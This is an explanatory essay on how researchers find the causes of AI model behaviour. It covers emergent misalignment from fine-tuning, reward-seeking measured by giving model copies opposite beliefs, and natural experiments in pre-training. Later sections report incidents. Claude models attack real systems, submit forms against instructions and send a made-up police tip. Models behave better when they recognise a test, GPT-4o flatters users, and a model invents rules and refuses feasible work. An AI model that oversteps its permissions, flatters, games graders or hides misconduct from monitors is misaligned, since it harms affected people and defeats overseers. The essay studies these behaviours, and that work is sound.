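Changing a model's training data can show where a lasting tendency comes from. Researchers usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that had security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the team called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives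 the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 that the team had fixed in advance.

Any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, so the result needed controls. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, such as a security course. The second control is more informative because it used the same code that produced the effect, so the malicious behaviour must depend on the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself.

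Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they made separate datasets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned three copies of GPT-4o on each dataset. Only the wrong answers produced broad misbehaviour. Using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers had the same effect. A reward is a single number, which can't teach a model much about how a villain talks, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already had some representation of such a character.

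To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after the fine-tuning, and then steered with them. Adding one feature, which they call a toxic persona, made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. This is stronger than most steering evidence because fine-tuning alone also makes the feature more active.

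Nadaf compares two explanations of why a narrow lesson has such broad effects. Either the bad examples are evidence about what kind of author the model is imitating, and the model changes how it imitates that author in all its answers, or the training happens to alter parts of the network that also affect unrelated behaviour. To test these explanations, Nadaf took Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, before it was trained on bad examples, and identified the directions in its activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misbehaviour from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the speaker directions to the original model produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of answers.

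This favours the idea that the fine-tuning uses something already in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour it was being trained on, which may be the only reason the broad misbehaviour did not appear. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs on code, insecure code led to misbehaviour in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers and the control, "educational" insecure code, in 4.5% to 8.0%, the opposite of the original pattern.

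Other explanations rely on properties of the model before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how badly it would answer afterwards. This correlation doesn't show which property of the activations matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations that rely on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal representations, and instead examines whether the narrow and broad behaviours already look similar to the original model.

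Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of the persona features. The documents that best matched the features were often stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misbehave, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. The features might still have come from such stories during pre-training, which uses vastly more text. However, the match between features and documents was only an association, and fine-tuning on the documents did not confirm a causal link.

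### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

Sometimes two explanations of a model's behaviour predict the same thing in every ordinary situation. For example, during reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's outputs. The model might do what its developers want, or it might do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, observing the model's behaviour can't show which explanation is correct.

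Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model "believes", in the sense of what it treats as true when it acts. They fine-tuned copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. The measure is:

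gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(leadership wants f, grader wants the opposite)

Here R is how often the model does f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe the preferences of both parties. In early tests where they described only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want it too, and adopted it. A model that follows the grader's preference might similarly be assuming that users share it. Documents that give the grader and users conflicting preferences rule out this explanation.

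Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish without the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
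| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They also tested harmless coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, where the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, the leadership or European law. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while gaps between the other parties changed little. If later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, all the gaps should have grown.

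The method worked on most models whose loyalties the researchers had planted, though a model trained to please users sometimes appeared to side slightly with the grader. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning creates a new model, which is a drawback because the conclusion is about the old one. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The individual percentages are therefore weak evidence about the original model, and the gaps between them are more informative.

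Since only training changes a model's weights, something in o3's reinforcement learning must have caused the difference between checkpoints. Comparing them can't show which part of the training was responsible, because everything the model learned between the checkpoints changed together. Some evidence comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on coding tasks the models could pass by cheating. On a coding-style preference, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

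### Natural experiments in pre-training

Pre-training a large model is too expensive to repeat for every question about its data. Measuring how much a model memorises a passage, for example, would ideally involve training it twice, once with the passage and once without. Lesci and colleagues instead look for natural experiments in a completed training run. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), they use difference-in-differences, with passages in place of the cities in the job-training example.

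The method relies on checkpoints and on the model reading its training data in batches. Suppose it reads a batch at step 1,000. The researcher measures how well the model predicts the passages in that batch just before and after that step, and does the same for passages it never trains on. In this invented example, the measure is the average logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token, so numbers closer to zero are better.

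| Passages | Just before the batch | Just after the batch | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the batch | −3.00 | −2.60 | −2.35 |
| Never trained on | −3.10 | −2.90 | −2.50 |

Predictions for the batch improve by 0.40 across step 1,000, but some of this would have happened anyway, because the model is getting better at predicting all text. Predictions for the other passages improve by 0.20, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. This makes each correct token about 22% more probable, since e^0.20 is about 1.22. Much later, predictions have improved since before the batch by 0.65 for the batch and 0.60 for the other passages. The effect has shrunk to 0.05, which means the model has forgotten most of what it memorised. Repeating the calculation at every checkpoint gives the profile in the paper's title.

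The estimate assumes that, without training on the batch, predictions for both groups would have improved equally. This is believable if the developers shuffled their data, because chance then decided which passages landed in the batch. It would be doubtful if the batch were all legal documents and the comparison passages were all recipes. The estimate also assumes that a passage has no effect before the model is trained on it, which is safe here. The result is an average over the batch and does not show whether the model memorised any particular passage.

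*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) applies regression discontinuity to the choice of tokeniser, which developers make before training. A tokeniser splits text into tokens. It builds its vocabulary by adding pieces of words one at a time until it reaches a fixed size. A piece in the vocabulary becomes one token, and the tokeniser splits a piece outside it into several. Comparing all the pieces inside the vocabulary with all those outside would be misleading, because the tokeniser tends to add common pieces first.

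Lesci and colleagues let the algorithm run past the vocabulary limit to see which pieces it would have added next. With a limit of 32,000, pieces 31,990 and 32,010 are probably about equally common, but only the first is a single token for the model. If the probability the model gives to such pieces jumps at the limit, the jump is therefore an effect of tokenisation. The estimate applies to pieces near the limit, not to common words such as "the".

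### How far the results carry

Fine-tuning the same model on the same data twice gives two different models, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. A researcher who samples 10,000 answers from one fine-tuned model learns a lot about that model but little about what another run would produce. The number of runs, known as seeds, therefore matters more than the number of answers. If a researcher fine-tunes three models on insecure code and three on secure code, the probability that all three insecure models misbehave more than all three secure ones by chance is 1 in 20. Wang and colleagues also used three seeds per dataset, but they found the effect in nine subjects, including code, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Højmark and colleagues had only one reinforcement learning run and acknowledge that other runs could differ.

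The method of measurement can also change the result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold substantially shifts the rate of emergent misalignment measured on the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate malice from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark therefore reports ability separately and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one.

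A result for one model also may not hold for others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns against treating this as a fixed ranking, citing another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

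## Explaining what deployed models did

When a deployed model misbehaves, investigators have records of the episode, such as the prompts, the model's replies, its written reasoning, what its tools returned and which version was running, rather than a controlled experiment. They may want to know what generally causes such behaviour, or what caused it this time. An experiment can answer the first question without answering the second. For example, paired prompts might show that the word "kill" makes a chatbot refuse harmless questions about stopping programs, but if one user's question about killing a program was refused, the cause may have been a filter outside the model.

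### When measuring is better than experimenting

The essay *When Observation Beats Experiment* uses purple rats to argue that observation can answer the second question better. Researchers suspect that a chemical, X, makes a strain of rats purple. When they reduce the amount of X in these rats, the colour disappears, and when they increase it in ordinary rats, the rats turn purple. X has passed the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency. But the colour comes from a pigment that forms from X and a second chemical, Y. In an invented version with numbers, the amount of pigment is X × Y, and rats are purple when it exceeds 10:

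| Rats | X | Y | Pigment | Purple? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Purple strain | 2 | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| Purple strain, X reduced | 1 | 8 | 8 | No |
| Ordinary, X increased | 8 | 2 | 16 | Yes |

Both experiments point to X. But the two strains naturally have the same amount of X, so this strain is purple because of its extra Y. Measuring both chemicals in both strains shows this.

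The measurement helps only if we already know that the pigment depends on X and Y, which takes experiments to find out. The discussion below the essay gives a real example from ageing research, where changing the amount of a substance may lengthen or shorten an animal's life even if that amount hardly changes during normal ageing. If a strain had high levels of both X and Y, measurement would reveal two causes but give us no way to choose between them.

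In November 2026, Anthropic denied accusations that it had trained its Claude models to sabotage users' work, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). Company representative Edwin Arbus suggested that the unfinished tasks users complained about might come from excessive caution. During long tasks, Claude sometimes makes up rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is able to do. For two days in June, there was another possible cause, because Anthropic was secretly limiting one model's help with developing advanced language models, using methods that may have included steering.

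A user can't tell from the output which of these causes is responsible, but records rule some of them out. The secret limits affected about 0.03% of traffic and ended on 10 June, so they can't explain a task that failed in November. For individual cases, Arbus asked users to send their session identifiers. Anthropic had seen the behaviour in models without its latest training changes, so those changes aren't necessary for it, though they could make it more common. In repeated programming tests, the new Mythos 5.2 left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for the older Fable 5.1.

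### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished the update on a Friday, edited the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

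The update as a whole clearly caused the change, since the flattery arrived with it and users got more balanced replies from the restored version. Identifying which part of the update was responsible is much harder. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, its "early assessment" was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

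Harmless changes can add up in this way, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 5 points above a flattering one, and changes A and B each add a signal that favours the flattering reply by 3 points. The candid reply still wins by 2 points with either change alone, but the flattering reply wins by 1 point with both. Separate tests of A and B would miss the problem, and undoing either change would fix it, so both are causes.

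To find such a combination by experiment, a developer has to train a version of the model for every possible combination of changes, which means 8 versions for three changes and 32 for five. OpenAI did not report any such retraining in its account. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Before the launch, OpenAI had run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users seemed to like the new model. But the test measured ratings, preferences and usage, which flattery can improve, and none of OpenAI's launch checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the measurements looked good. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were more informative here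 than the A/B test, which was a good experiment but measured the wrong outcome.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the model was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic inferred from the transcript that the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change its view.

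The transcript is good evidence of what the model's instructions allowed, but weaker evidence of why it sent the tip. The missing prohibition is an obvious possible cause. But in another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission and still submitted a form several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form because, according to Search Engine Journal, its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. Clearer instructions might have prevented the police tip, but probably not these two cases. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in the report as persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it can't finish a task as given. This label is useful for grouping the cases, but it describes what the models did more than it explains why they did it.

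Records also help only if somebody finds them and reads them correctly. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. In an earlier investigation of more serious incidents, Anthropic (2026) searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents it now knows about. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

A model's written reasoning can mislead its readers. In the worst of the four incidents, an automated monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions as suspicious, but about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results. Transcripts may also be false. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that 7% of the transcripts it examined in that case were spoofed.

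### Rerunning an episode

All four incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected, and they attacked real systems. In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents to the models' belief that everything they could reach was simulated, because the models had often written this in their reasoning. In September it withdrew this explanation and said that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

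Between the two reports, Anthropic had run experiments on the transcripts:

1. The researchers cut a transcript shortly before an action they wanted to explain.
2. They changed one element, such as a tool's output, an instruction or a sentence of the model's reasoning.
3. They let the model continue from that point many times, with and without the change. For longer continuations, another model made up the tools' responses.
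4. A language model judged whether each continuation included the action, and the researchers compared the rates.

A transcript contains everything the model had to work with, so researchers can rerun the model a hundred times from the point just before a decision, which biologists cannot do with an animal.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, so the July explanation didn't fit. The researchers tested whether evidence about the company or evidence about permission would change what it did:

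| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice from the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the user forbidding access | 0% |

The model's actions depended on whether it had permission and hardly changed with further evidence that the company was real. With the site's notice, nearly all the remaining activity was reading.

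We can also use these rates to estimate whether a notice would have prevented the original action. The model acted in 69 of every 100 reruns without the notice and 23 of every 100 with it. It would have acted even with the notice in at most 23 of those 69 reruns, so in at least 46, or two thirds, it acted only because the notice was missing. If the reruns accurately reproduce the original episode, the chance that a notice would have prevented the action is therefore between 67% and 100%. The user's message would almost certainly have prevented it.

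Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, responded differently. It published a malicious software package on a public site while describing its surroundings as simulated. Adding signs that the systems were real, just before the model committed to this plan, raised the share of reruns that mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted stayed at about 45%. The model gave up its original route only when told outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then 22% of reruns looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns came in between.

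An unreleased research model stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name, which made it seem better behaved. When the researchers reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases, and it never stopped when they replaced the real name with a fictitious one. Recognising the name therefore did cause the model to stop, though only rarely. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about 68% of runs would have stopped within 200 actions (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68). If the chances were strongly correlated, most runs might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

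The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it. The model stopped every time when they wrote that the situation was real, and never when they wrote that it was a simulation. Neutral text raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%, so part of any such effect may come from the insertion itself.

Reruns are less reliable when they don't closely reproduce the original circumstances. Real websites change, invented tool responses may look unrealistic, and an inserted line may not resemble anything the model would normally see. A rerun from late in a transcript also starts with a history of misbehaviour, which the model may continue. Starting from the beginning avoids this but makes rare events hard to study. For example, 100 reruns have a 99% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one session out of 10,000. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts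 more than the individual rates, since the model that judges the reruns may be too strict or too lenient.

Even perfect reruns would show only which features of a situation led to an action, not how training made the model respond to them that way. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training and didn't find one. The company had trained two versions, and the one it released was trained without some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. That version also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions, so comparing the two can't show what either change did on its own.

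In a later experiment, the researchers continued training from a shared midpoint with more tasks of this kind. The resulting model scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. This is better evidence that such training helps, although it compares only two training runs. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a model trained on 80 tasks with exploitable rewards later attacked systems in simulations, while the same model without that training did nothing comparable. This shows that such training is a possible cause of the behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents.

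### Models that recognise a test

METR (2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system detecting that it is being evaluated. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to report full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. In its report on the model, quoted by Willison, Anthropic explained that the model often said it was being tested and probably recognised tests more often than it said so. The company therefore didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in the real situations that the tests imitated.

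Upstox reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic called the effect moderate and thought it did not hide important problems. In April, according to TechRadar (2026), researchers who examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview reported that it often did not voice its awareness of its situation. Searching a model's reasoning for phrases such as "this is a test" would therefore miss some cases.

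A model may also know a test in advance. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs. Several later models never did so in the original test, but Anthropic cautioned that knowing about the test beforehand might have influenced the results.

A model that recognises a test may look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did this only in runs where they had correctly said that the environment was simulated, so the test may exaggerate how often they would cause harm in real use.

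Suppose that two invented models recognise 80% of tests and mistake 5% of real sessions for tests:

| | Harm when it suspects a test | Harm otherwise | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Model B | 30% | 0% | 24% | 1.5% |

Model A looks safer than model B in tests, although A is about six times as harmful in deployment. As in the Lucas critique, a rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. A researcher who knew when each model suspected a test could correct for this with the adjustment formula, weighting the rates with and without suspicion by how often each condition occurs in deployment. But unspoken suspicion is hard to measure, and the tests that a model fails to recognise may differ from the others in ways besides realism.

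The direction of causation is also uncertain. A model may cause harm because it believes it is in a simulation, or it may conclude that it is in one as an excuse to finish its task. In the reruns, the research model always stopped when its reasoning began by asserting that the situation was real, which fits the first explanation better. Mythos 5 mentioned that the systems might be real and continued anyway, which fits the second better.

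A more direct experiment is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. The researcher steers the model by subtracting the direction in its activations that separates prompts that look like tests from prompts that look like real use, then reruns the test. If misbehaviour increases more than it does with random directions, the model probably behaved better in the original test because it recognised it as a test. But the direction may also represent something else, such as fiction, and steering can produce unnatural activations. The steered model's behaviour could therefore be a poor forecast of behaviour in deployment, even if it showed that the ordinary test was misleading.

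Records of real use avoid some of these problems, since most of the people a deployed model talks to aren't testing it. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. If a million similar sessions pass without an incident, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three per million. This assumes that somebody would have noticed an incident, but Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false police tip.
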